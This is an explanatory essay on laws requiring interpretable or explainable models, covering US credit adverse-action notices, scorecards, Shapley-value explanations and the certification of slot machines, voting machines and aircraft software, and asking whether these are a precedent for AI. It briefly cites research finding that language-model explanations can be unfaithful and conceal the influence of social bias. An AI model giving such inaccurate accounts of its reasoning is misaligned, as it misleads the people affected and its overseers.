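# Legal mandates for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, and whether they are a precedent for AI

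## Interpretable models, explanations and the kinds of law that ask for them

Lenders, insurers, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs, which patient needs treatment and who goes free before trial. Several bodies of law require such models to be explainable, open to inspection or simple. US creditors have had to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s. US regulators also review many insurance prices and some medical software before companies may use them, courts have ruled on secret scores in government decisions, and the European Union's data protection law and AI Act both include duties to explain. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can now write small, readable models for other people to use. A legislature could therefore require that the readable model make the decision and that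 the frontier model only help to build it. Whether the older laws are a precedent for such a rule depends on what they required and how people acted under them.

### One loan refused in three ways

Suppose a woman applies for a personal loan. Her debt payments take 38% of her income, she missed one payment in the past year, she has held her job for two years and her oldest credit account is six years old. The lender uses a scorecard, a model that gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. The figures below are invented.

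| Fact | Points available | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | none 25, one 10, more 0 | 10 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | under 20%: 25, 20–35%: 15, over 35%: 5 | 5 |
| Years in current job | over five 20, one to five 12, under one 5 | 12 |
| Age of oldest account in years | over ten 20, three to ten 12, under three 5 | 12 |
| Total (the lender requires 50) | | 39 |

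She can see that she failed because she lost 20 points on debt and 15 on the missed payment, compared with the best possible answers. She can also work out that a clean payment record would have brought her score to 54 and got her the loan. Cutting her debt payments to 30% of income would have brought it only to 49, and she would still have been refused.

The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning that a trained person can follow the whole calculation. A short list of rules also qualifies. Rudin, a computer scientist, gives an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Its rules predict rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else, they predict no arrest. Rudin doubts that one definition of interpretability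 could fit every field, but she treats brevity as a useful guide for data in tables, because people can hold only about seven things in mind.

Another lender runs the same application through boosted trees. Each tree is a small flowchart of tests that ends in a number, and the model adds up the numbers from hundreds or thousands of trees to estimate the risk of default. Such models now dominate credit benchmarks, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit scoring. They are also very hard to read. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, trained one on records from the online lender LendingClub and allowed it up to 10,000 trees with as many as 63 end points each. (They call the result interpretable, which gives an idea of how loosely researchers use the word.)

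A model of that size is a black box. Rudin uses the term both for a function too complicated for anyone to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret, and a secret model may still be simple enough to understand. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, takes more than 130 inputs, but Rudin concludes from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if the company published it.

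The lender with the boosted trees must still give the applicant reasons, so it uses a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after the model has run. A common choice is the Shapley value, which divides the output among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be added. Suppose the model predicts an 8% risk of default for an average applicant. Adding only this applicant's debt raises the figure to 12%, adding only her missed payment raises it to 10%, and adding both raises it to 20%. If debt is added first, it accounts for 4 percentage points and the missed payment for 8. If the missed payment is added first, it accounts for 2 points and debt for 10. The averages are 7 points for debt and 5 for the missed payment, which add up to the full 12-point increase.

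The two averages add up to the right total, but they don't show that half of the extra risk came from having both problems at once. An applicant who took "5 points" as the amount her missed payment added to her risk would be wrong, since removing it would lower her risk by 8. Real models also have too many inputs for anyone to try every order. AlMarri and colleagues had 21 inputs and sampled only four orders per loan, which still took about 440 runs of the model for each loan.

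Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then be identical to the model and nobody would need the original. She adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still misdescribe it. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so a stand-in model could match most of the predictions with a rule about race, which the original never used. Her argument is strongest against such stand-ins. Shapley values, by contrast, are computed by running the original model, so they do describe something real about it, namely an average. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) add that a small change in the input can produce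 a drastically different post-hoc explanation, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

A lender could also give the whole file to a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and ask it for a probability and a one-sentence explanation. AlMarri and colleagues did this with three small open models. They scored each on how often it ranked a repaid loan above a defaulted one, where guessing gets 0.50. The LLMs scored 0.61 to 0.67 and the boosted trees 0.73. We can infer little about frontier models from these scores, and the explanations matter more here. All three LLMs answered that heavier debt makes repayment less likely, but for one of them the Shapley values showed the opposite at high levels of debt. The test was fairly weak because the researchers asked about debt in a separate prompt and computed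 the Shapley values on just 250 loans.

A more general reason for doubt is that, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues, an LLM generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how it reached that answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) compared the factors that LLM explanations implied were influential with the factors that actually changed the answers, and found that some explanations hid the influence of social bias. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from every model tested helped other models predict its behaviour, and in the best cases removed roughly a third of the predictors' mistakes. The explanations therefore carry real information, but an improvement of that size is not much help to an applicant who wants to know why one lender refused one loan.

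The scorecard also differs from the LLM in being an inspectable artifact, a fixed object that people can read and test before anyone uses it. Boosted trees are fixed too, and an examiner can test them thoroughly but would learn very little from reading them. An LLM's behavior may not even be fixed because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, it picks each word partly at random and can give different outputs for the same input.

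### Four kinds of legal duty

Legislators have not settled what they mean by explainability. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) found no general definition in European or French law. The laws are therefore easier to sort by what they require people to do.

The most familiar duty is to give reasons to the person affected. In US lending, this duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) notes. According to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), private companies generally don't have to give reasons, whereas public bodies often have to give fuller ones. In Europe, *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) says that administrations must state all the factual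 and legal grounds of a decision, and that judges must also answer the parties' arguments. A lender can usually produce reasons without changing its model, by computing Shapley values for the boosted trees it already uses, but the applicant can't check whether those reasons are true.

A law can also require developers to disclose documentation to users, such as the doctor who relies on a tool or the bank that bought it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues review banking guidelines of this type, which call for a record of a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. Documentation doesn't change how the model calculates its output. It can make a model understandable if the only obstacle was secrecy, as with COMPAS, but it helps much less if the model is too complex to follow.

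Under a duty of prior inspection, an authority examines a model before it is put into use. The examiner may read the calculation itself, as an actuary reads a table of insurance rates, or may look only at test results. A black box can pass a review of test results without being redesigned. It must then stay fixed, because a model that keeps learning soon differs from the one the examiner approved. If the examiner insists on reading the calculation, the developer may have to build an interpretable model instead.

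The remaining kind of requirement restricts the form of the model. Examples are a list of permitted model types and Rudin's proposal to bar black boxes from some decisions where an interpretable model performs as well. A developer cannot comply by adding anything to a black box. The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), suggests one such restriction, that insurers could deploy only simple and explainable systems. This is an option, not a legal duty, and the same paragraph also accepts complex systems that come with tools such as Shapley values.

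A duty to understand or explain a model can in practice rule out complex models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, in a standard that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, treats a bought-in model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. The rule is written as a requirement to understand the model, but it would exclude most large neural networks. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, similarly argues that explainability rules in banking generally would in effect prohibit the most advanced models if supervisors applied them strictly. How an authority enforces a duty can therefore matter as much as which kind of duty it is.

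### Design time and run time

Design time is when people build a decision system, and run time is when the system makes decisions. All of the laws above apply to run time in some way, because that is when somebody is denied a loan or pays a higher premium. There is less reason for them to require that the builder be transparent. A loan applicant can't see how the statistician who drew up a scorecard reasoned, but doesn't need to, because the scorecard itself is readable.

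The idea under test applies this to AI by using a powerful opaque system to help build a readable model, and letting only the readable model decide. Parts of this idea are not new. Rudin accepts opaque methods for exploring data and setting an accuracy target, as long as they are not the end product. The IAIS paper mentions using complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built a working version called CLIPPER. In each round, CLIPPER draws up to 100 labelled examples, favouring those the earlier rules fail to explain, and prompts an LLM to write one new rule as a short piece of code. It then tests the rule on all the training data and gives it a weight that grows with the ratio of right matches to wrong ones. The finished model classifies a new case by adding the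 weights of the matching rules to a fixed starting number and checking whether the total is above zero. It is effectively a scorecard and runs without an LLM.

The median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the setup. In one comparison on tabular data, where both methods were given only 100 examples per round, the LLM's rules got 22.5% of test cases wrong, compared with 23.4% for those of an older search algorithm. When the older algorithm could search all the data and the LLM received summary statistics from it, their error rates were about the same. These results show that a cheap LLM (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) can build the rule sets. They don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by giving up boosted trees, because the comparison was only between rule learners.

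A reviewer can read a finished rule and strike it out, but cannot see where it came from. Kumar and colleagues credit the LLM's advantage to background knowledge, and its error rate rose when they replaced the names in the data with meaningless labels. Some of what goes into a rule therefore comes from outside the data. A short rule can also be obscure. The prompt called for simple combinations of conditions, but the software would have accepted more general code, so a law built on this idea would need to define "readable" carefully.

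### Three questions for each law

A refusal letter generated from boosted trees may satisfy a duty to give reasons without any change to the model, so compliance alone doesn't show that the law changed what developers built. Better evidence would be a firm that dropped a black-box model, simplified one, or sold different versions in places with different rules.

Anyone can check the stated reasons for a scorecard's decision against its points, but checking the reasons given for a black box's decision requires a test of faithfulness, meaning whether they match how the model reached the decision. If a law requires explanations without providing for such a test, a great many false reasons may go unnoticed.

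An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be of no use to the person who receives it. The IAIS paper offers a sample explanation in which driving history contributed 40% to a premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. A driver could read that and still not know how much a year without accidents would save. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a lay person may get more from being told that the bank would have approved the mortgage if average debt had been 15% lower. A supervisor needs different information, including how the insurer collected its data and why it made its technical choices.

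None of these laws was a controlled experiment, and the question about developers is the easiest to get wrong. A lender that ran a scorecard in 1985 did not have boosted trees as an alternative. Data were scarce, computing was expensive, and staff kept using the methods they knew. Financial firms also have their own reasons to distrust a model they do not understand, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out. Other pressures favour black boxes whatever the law requires. Rudin notes that companies profit from secrecy, that interpretable models can take more work to build, and that many analysts never learned how to build them. Sources also disagree about how much performance a firm gives up by using a simple model. Rudin finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on well-prepared tabular data, while *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes a gap in credit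 scoring so large that lenders will not give up the complex models. If Rudin is right, a simple model in a regulated industry is weak evidence that the regulation worked, because the firm gave up little by using it.

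## 1974–2010: reasons for refusing credit and the points-based scorecard

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, but did not require them to explain their decisions. Congress added a duty to give reasons for refusing credit in the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, which also extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights.

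Under the amendments, a lender had 30 days to answer an application. A lender that refused credit had to either state specific reasons at once or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The applicant then had 60 days to ask, and the lender had another 30 to reply. The duty to give reasons also applied when a lender revoked credit, changed the terms of an existing arrangement or refused to lend roughly the amount requested. Lenders with 150 or fewer applications a year could give their reasons orally.

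### What the government expected reasons to do

President Ford's staff paid little attention to this part of the bill. The White House's *H.R. 6516* (1976), the file of memos that preceded his signature, covers in more detail the Arab boycott of Israel and the fear that foreign investors would press American firms to discriminate against Jews. The draft of Ford's signing statement has only one sentence on the duty to state reasons.

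The fullest argument in the file for requiring lenders to give reasons comes from the general counsel of the federal Office of Consumer Affairs. He expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would have an incentive to judge people only on relevant criteria. He also expected reasons to make the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 more useful. That act already required a lender to name the credit bureau whose report had contributed to a refusal, and it gave consumers a right to learn what the bureau held on them. An applicant who knew the reason for the refusal would know which information to check in the bureau's file, and could dispute it if it was wrong.

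Critics in Congress had complained about the cost of written notices. The general counsel replied that the cost would be negligible, since nearly all the affected lenders were already sending FCRA notices. This somewhat understated the cost, because the reasons differ from one applicant to the next, while a lender can print the same bureau's name on every letter.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the rules under ECOA, also considers notices educational. In a circular on the duty, CFPB (2024) describes them as a way for people to learn why a lender refused them and to improve their credit standing. It cites the Senate's 1976 report on the bill and *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation*, a 1983 appeals court decision.

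These aims require different information. To find a mistake, an applicant only needs to know which fact counted against her. To improve her chances, she also needs to know how far she fell short. Discrimination is harder still to detect from a letter. If a lender tells a woman that it refused her because of her length of employment, she cannot tell whether it accepted men who had held their jobs for just as long. To find out, somebody has to compare many applications or examine the lender's standards directly.

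An applicant who sued could learn much more about a lender's scorecard than one who had only the lender's letter. The conference committee, which settled the final text, confirmed that nothing in the Act protected a lender's credit standards from disclosure in court or agency proceedings. It also allowed punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case and, in a class action, up to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever was less. The House had wanted to limit punitive damages to wilful violations, but the committee dropped that condition. The Commerce Department complained that a lender might therefore have to pay them for a first, unintended mistake.

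### What a notice has to contain

The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and was responsible for them until July 2011, when most of that responsibility passed to the CFPB, as the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) records. Lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, including the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score, which is true of almost anyone a lender refuses.

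In its current form, the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons for refusing credit to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

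The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. But it must name the real factor even when the connection with repayment is obscure, as in the commentary's example of the age of the applicant's car.

The same duty applies when a loan officer makes the decision, and the reasons must come from the parts of the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. Many lenders combine a score with a human review, and the commentary then ties the reasons to the stage that led to the refusal. If the score alone led to it, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the officer looked at facts that the system had already scored. If the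 score fell in a band between passing and failing and an officer then refused the application, the lender must give reasons from both stages. If a single fact such as bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

Under the commentary, a lender that has enough information to decide also may not give "incomplete application" as its reason for refusing credit just because some item is missing.

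Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal beside tick boxes. If a lender's real reason is missing from the list, it may not tick the nearest match. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not the broader "insufficient credit references".

The woman in the earlier example scored 39 points on a scorecard that required 50. A lawful notice could list her debt payments as a share of income and her missed payments as the reasons, without including her points, the pass mark or the table. She could not work out which change would have got her the loan without the scorecard, which the notice duty gives her no right to see.

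The FCRA now requires a second list of reasons when a credit score contributes to a refusal. The lender must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. The statutory definition, which CFPB quotes, lists these factors in order of their effect on the score. They explain the score, but the lender's decision may also have depended on other things. For instance, a bureau's score might be low because of heavy card balances, while the lender refused the loan because the applicant had just changed jobs. The commentary therefore does not accept the key factors as a substitute for the reasons ECOA requires.

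The FCRA also goes further than ECOA by requiring notices from landlords, employers and insurers who act on a consumer report. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, lenders must also send notices when they refuse credit because of information from certain other outside parties or from a corporate affiliate.

The notice rules have outlasted other parts of Regulation B. A CFPB rule that took effect in July 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination if it fell more heavily on a protected group. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that the rule left adverse-action notices unchanged and that a lawsuit seeks to overturn it. If the rule stands, applicants will still learn which factors counted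 against them, but they will have fewer grounds to object when a neutral-looking factor works mostly against people like them.

### The separate test of statistical soundness

Regulation B has another requirement for scoring systems, which arose from a dispute about age. The House committee that first reported the 1976 bill wanted lenders to consider age in judging creditworthiness only when it helped an applicant who might otherwise be refused. The committee had heard of lenders that stopped giving credit to people at about 65, although their own records suggested that older customers were safer. Figures from the retailer Montgomery Ward, reprinted in the White House file, show that customers aged 18 to 24 were two to eight months behind on 7.95% of the money they owed, compared with 1.63% for customers aged 65 and over.

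The final Act let lenders score age if the scoring system was statistically sound and did not count old age against anyone. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003) sets four conditions for a system to qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The system must come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. Its purpose must be to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests. The developer must build and validate it by accepted statistical methods. The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it if its predictions get worse.

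A simplified example shows how a scorecard can meet the first condition. Suppose nine of a lender's past borrowers repaid for every one who defaulted. Among homeowners the ratio was 18 to 1, twice the overall odds, and among people with more than five years in the same job it was 27 to 1, three times the overall odds. If home ownership and time in a job are unrelated apart from their link with repayment, the odds for a homeowner with more than five years in the same job are 9 × 2 × 3, or 54 to 1.

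Clerks find adding easier than multiplying, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If the lender gives 20 points for each doubling of the odds, owning a home, which doubles them, earns 20 points. A long-held job, which triples them, earns 20 × log₂3, or about 32 points. The total of 52 points corresponds to a sixfold increase in the odds, as before.

The facts overlap. People who stay in one job are also more likely to own a home, for example, so setting the points for each fact separately would count part of the same advantage twice. Developers correct for this by estimating all the points together, usually with a form of regression. Each fact still earns the same points whatever the other facts are, so the table cannot represent a case in which two problems together are worse than the sum of their separate effects.

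None of the four conditions requires the system to be readable. Any model could qualify if it was built from suitable data, predicted well and continued to do so. Failing the test doesn't make a system unlawful, but Regulation B then classes it with a loan officer's judgement, and the lender can no longer give points for age. The test therefore gave lenders a reason to use statistics and keep checking them, but not to prefer a short table over a complicated formula.

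### One scorecard and two lawful answers

A scorecard shows how many points each factor earned, but identifying the "principal reasons" for a refusal also requires a baseline for measuring the applicant's shortfall. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

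The two methods can disagree. Suppose a lender requires 110 points and refuses a man who scores 70. All the figures are invented.

| Factor | Maximum | His points | Average, those who just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall from those who just passed | Shortfall from all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 15 | 38 | 45 | 23 | 30 |
| Debt | 55 | 20 | 29 | 30 | 9 | 10 |
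| Time in job | 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 5 | 10 |
| Time at address | 30 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 185 | 70 | 112 | 135 | 42 | 65 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects payment record and debt, while the second selects payment record and time at address. Both lists are accurate, and the commentary permits both methods.

The difference matters to the applicant because he may try to pay off some of his debt if the letter lists it as a reason, but he can do little about his time at his address except stay there. Neither change would be enough on its own, since full marks for debt would bring his total to 105 and full marks for time at address would bring it to 90. Full marks for payment record would bring it to 115, but the lender doesn't have to tell him that in the letter.

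A third method would measure each shortfall from the factor's maximum score. His shortfalls would then be 45, 35, 15 and 20 points, and the reasons would be payment record and debt, as under the first method. The commentary doesn't name this method, and it allows other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of one of the two it names. Agreement in one case would not establish that. Measuring from the maximum also makes a factor more likely to be given as a reason if it has a high maximum that few people reach. Debt ranks second here partly because it is worth up to 55 points, although the average applicant earns only 30.

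The comparison with all applicants is also a simple case of the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. On a scorecard, each factor adds the same points in any order. If the calculation starts from the average of all applicants, each factor's Shapley value is therefore the applicant's points minus the average points for that factor. For this man's payment record, that is 15 minus 45, or −30.

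*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that US law requires the reasons in a notice to be faithful to the model, but that this standard is incomplete because someone testing faithfulness must decide which cases to compare, what result would support the explanation and how to combine the results. The paper shows that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

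One test they discuss removes the facts named in an explanation and measures how much the model's output changes. For the scorecard, this would mean replacing the man's points on the two named factors with average points. Using the averages of applicants who just passed, replacing payment record and debt raises his total by 32 points, while replacing payment record and time at address raises it by 28, so the first list looks better. Using the averages of all applicants, the increases are 40 and 45, so the second list looks better.

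The disagreement here arises in a four-row table, so complexity cannot be the cause. A readable model shows exactly what each fact contributed, and an examiner who has the scorecard and the averages can repeat the lender's selection exactly. But the lender still chooses the comparison, which gives it some room to pick the more convenient reasons. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly warns that the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations can let a company choose one that is hard to contest.

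I would not treat the two methods as equally useful to applicants, though.

Someone who wants to know what would have got him the loan learns more from being compared with people who barely got one than with everybody.

### How scorecards spread, and what the notices changed

Lenders were using scorecards before the law required them to give reasons for refusing credit. Fair, Isaac and Company, the firm behind the FICO score, opened in 1956 and was selling scorecards to lenders by the end of that decade. The 1976 Act refers to scoring systems, so Congress was legislating with them in mind. In 1989 Fair Isaac introduced a general-purpose score calculated from credit bureau files, and mortgage lenders widely adopted such scores in the 1990s.

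General-purpose credit scores limited what lenders could explain in a notice. A lender could look up every point on its own scorecard, but when it bought a score, it received only a number and a few reason codes, which stood for standard phrases such as "too many recent inquiries". The seller kept the formula secret, so even a simple formula was a black box to both the lender and the applicant, and the notice duty did not change that.

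Critics also doubted whether the reasons made sense. The marketing scholar Noel Capon objected in 1982 that scoring systems predicted repayment without explaining it, since their developers would use any fact that correlated with repayment. The law largely accepted this practice. The Office of Consumer Affairs had hoped that lenders would use only relevant criteria, but under the soundness test a criterion needs only to help predict repayment. An applicant who is refused a loan partly because she has an old car is entitled to learn that the car counted, but the lender does not have to explain why an old car makes default more likely, and may not know.

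It is much harder to say whether notices changed what applicants did. *An Empirical Analysis of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* used a nationwide survey by the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center, which asked consumers about credit refusals and what they believed the reasons were. Such answers can show what people thought had happened, but cannot establish whether the lender's reasons were true or whether notices led people to pay down debts or correct their files.

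A convincing study would need similar applicants who did not receive reasons, but a national rule leaves few of them. Comparing people who asked for reasons with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who asked were probably more determined to get credit. The 1976 predictions are plausible, especially the one about errors, because a notice that cites a missed payment gives the applicant something specific to check. But applicants cannot use a notice to find a mistake in the scorecard itself, such as the wrong number of points for a correct fact.

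The duty to give reasons did make simple models more convenient. Both methods in the commentary rely on each factor having its own score, as it does in a scorecard. In a model where the effect of debt depends on income, job and payment record, debt has no single score, so the lender must find another way to select its reasons. This extra work may have discouraged some lenders from trying more complex models.

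There is little reason to think that the duty to give reasons was the main cause of the scorecard's popularity. Lenders were using additive scorecards before the duty existed, and scarce data and costly computing favoured such models whatever the law required. A lender could also comply without any model, by having an officer decide and write down the reasons. The popularity of scorecards up to 2010 therefore does not show whether the duty kept models simple or lenders would have used scorecards anyway.

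## Since the 1980s: software approved only as a fixed, inspected version

Slot machines, voting machines and aircraft software must be examined before use, as must many insurance rates and medical devices. Approval covers only the version that the examiner saw, so a manufacturer that changes the program generally has to apply again. US credit law, by contrast, has never required lenders to show anyone a scorecard before using it.

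### Slot machines and voting machines

Slot machine makers typically send their software, including its source code, to a laboratory run or approved by the gambling regulator. Examiners read the code, test the random-number generator and calculate what share of the money staked the machine will pay back. US voting machines go through a similar process. Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, a federal commission accredits the laboratories and certifies the systems, but each state decides whether to require federal certification.

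The laboratory's inspection would achieve little if the manufacturer could then install a different program. The laboratory therefore runs the approved files through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the program produces a completely different string, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to write a second program that produces the same string. An inspector in a casino or an election office can calculate the string for the installed program and compare it with the laboratory's without understanding the program.

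Checking versions can catch unapproved software. In 2003, California audited Diebold's voting equipment and found that all 17 counties using it had software the state had not certified.

But a match shows only that the installed program is the one that passed. In 2007 California's secretary of state asked University of California researchers to examine three voting systems that had passed official testing, and they found serious security flaws in all three. The laboratories had tested the systems against a published standard, while the researchers tried to break in. The state withdrew its approval, then restored it with extra conditions. Gambling regulators had similar trouble in 2014, when a group based in Russia was beating slot machines in US casinos by filming the play and predicting when the random-number generator would produce a win. Nobody had tampered with the machines, so a hash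 check would have found nothing wrong.

Inspectors can also be dishonest. Ronald Harris, who checked gambling software for the state of Nevada in the early 1990s, used his access to rig slot machines so that they paid out after a player inserted coins in a particular sequence.

Approval also slows updates. In 2019 many US election offices still relied on Windows 7, which Microsoft was about to stop supporting. A manufacturer that moved to a newer operating system had to send its voting system back for testing. An election office may therefore have to choose between a certified system with a known flaw and a repaired but uncertified one.

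### Tracing aircraft code to its requirements

The aviation industry published its first standard for airborne software, DO-178, in the early 1980s. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes the current version, DO-178C, as the main document US, European and Canadian authorities use to approve commercial aircraft software. The standard's principle, according to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), is that developers must be able to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. They must also test the program against the requirements and justify or remove any line that serves no requirement.

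The certification work increases with the harm a failure could do. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) describes five levels, from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level C has 62, level D has 26 and level E has none.

The tests also become more thorough. Suppose a program warns the crew if another aircraft is near and closing. At level C the tests must run every statement in the code, which takes only one test, with both conditions true. Level B requires tests of both outcomes, so the developer adds a case with no warning. At level A the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three cases: near and closing, near but not closing, and closing but not near.

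Tracing cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, it told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the crew that was obeying it, but its logic did not allow this. Engineers later corrected the logic, and European rules gave existing airliners until December 2015 to install the new version. That was more than 13 years after the accident, though some of that time was spent designing the change and refitting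 fleets.

Neural networks fit DO-178C badly. A network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this over several layers. The program that does this arithmetic is short and nearly the same for every network, so a few tests can run every line but reveal almost nothing about the weights, which determine what the network does. No single weight corresponds to a requirement either. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with the conventional process only up to level C, and only for some uses, such as recognising runway signs.

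### ACAS X: an optimizer writes the table

TCAS consists of rules that engineers wrote by hand over many years. Anyone with the specification can read them, but a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), says that the justification for some rules "has been lost".

Its planned successor, ACAS X, has a different design. Its developers do not write rules about when to climb. They describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, in probabilities, and assign a cost to each bad result. A near collision has a very high cost, while an alert has a low one, with a further charge for reversing earlier advice. An optimizer then finds the action with the lowest expected cost in every situation. This is a Markov decision process, meaning that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation and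 the action taken. For a situation *s*, the optimizer calculates

V(s) = minimum over actions a of [ c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

where c(a) is the cost of the action itself, P is the probability of moving to the next situation s′, and V(s′) is the expected cost from there on. The optimizer starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards.

For example, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10 (both figures are invented). In the last step before a possible collision, two aircraft are at the same altitude. If the system does nothing, they have a 20% chance of colliding, for an expected penalty of 200. An alert to climb reduces the chance to 2%, so its expected penalty is 10 + 20 = 30. The optimizer stores "climb" for this situation, with a penalty of 30. Now suppose that one step earlier, the aircraft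 have a 10% chance of drifting into this situation and are otherwise safe. Waiting has an expected penalty of 10% of 30, or 3, while an alert has a penalty of at least 10, so the optimizer stores "no alert".

Kochenderfer and colleagues show a simplified version of the logic in which the system delays its alert when two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, because it will soon be clearer which one will end up higher. This delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

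In their 2012 account, the optimizer took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Only the table is installed on the aircraft. Once a second, the aircraft's computer estimates where the other aircraft might be, looks up the scores for the possible positions, weights them by likelihood and chooses the best action. Regulators can certify the table, and manufacturers can update the system by loading a new table without changing the code.

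In simulations, ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. But on approaches to parallel runways it gave 38% more alerts, because the developers had not explicitly modelled such approaches. They discovered this by running the table through simulated encounters, and probably no one would have noticed it by reading the numbers in the table. Correcting the problem requires changing the model and generating a new table.

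### Checking a table that nobody can read

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table for it with 120 million grid points, each a combination of distance, angles, speeds, time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and previous advice. Every point has five scores, one for each possible action. Reading one point a second would take a person almost four years, but a computer can go through them all in minutes. Because the number of points is finite, a tester can run the same check on every one, such as whether the system advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

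Boniol, Brunel and colleagues carried out checks of this kind in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). They turned each of five tables, one for each possible piece of previous advice, into a flowchart of yes-or-no questions and merged identical branches. They then searched for situations that broke any of ten properties that earlier researchers had expected the system to have. Four of the ten failed on at least one table, and the original tables contained the same exceptions.

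An exception doesn't show whether the table is wrong or the expectation was too strict, so someone who understands collision avoidance still has to decide. The unexpected behavior may be justified, as it was with the delayed alerts, or the optimizer's model may be missing something.

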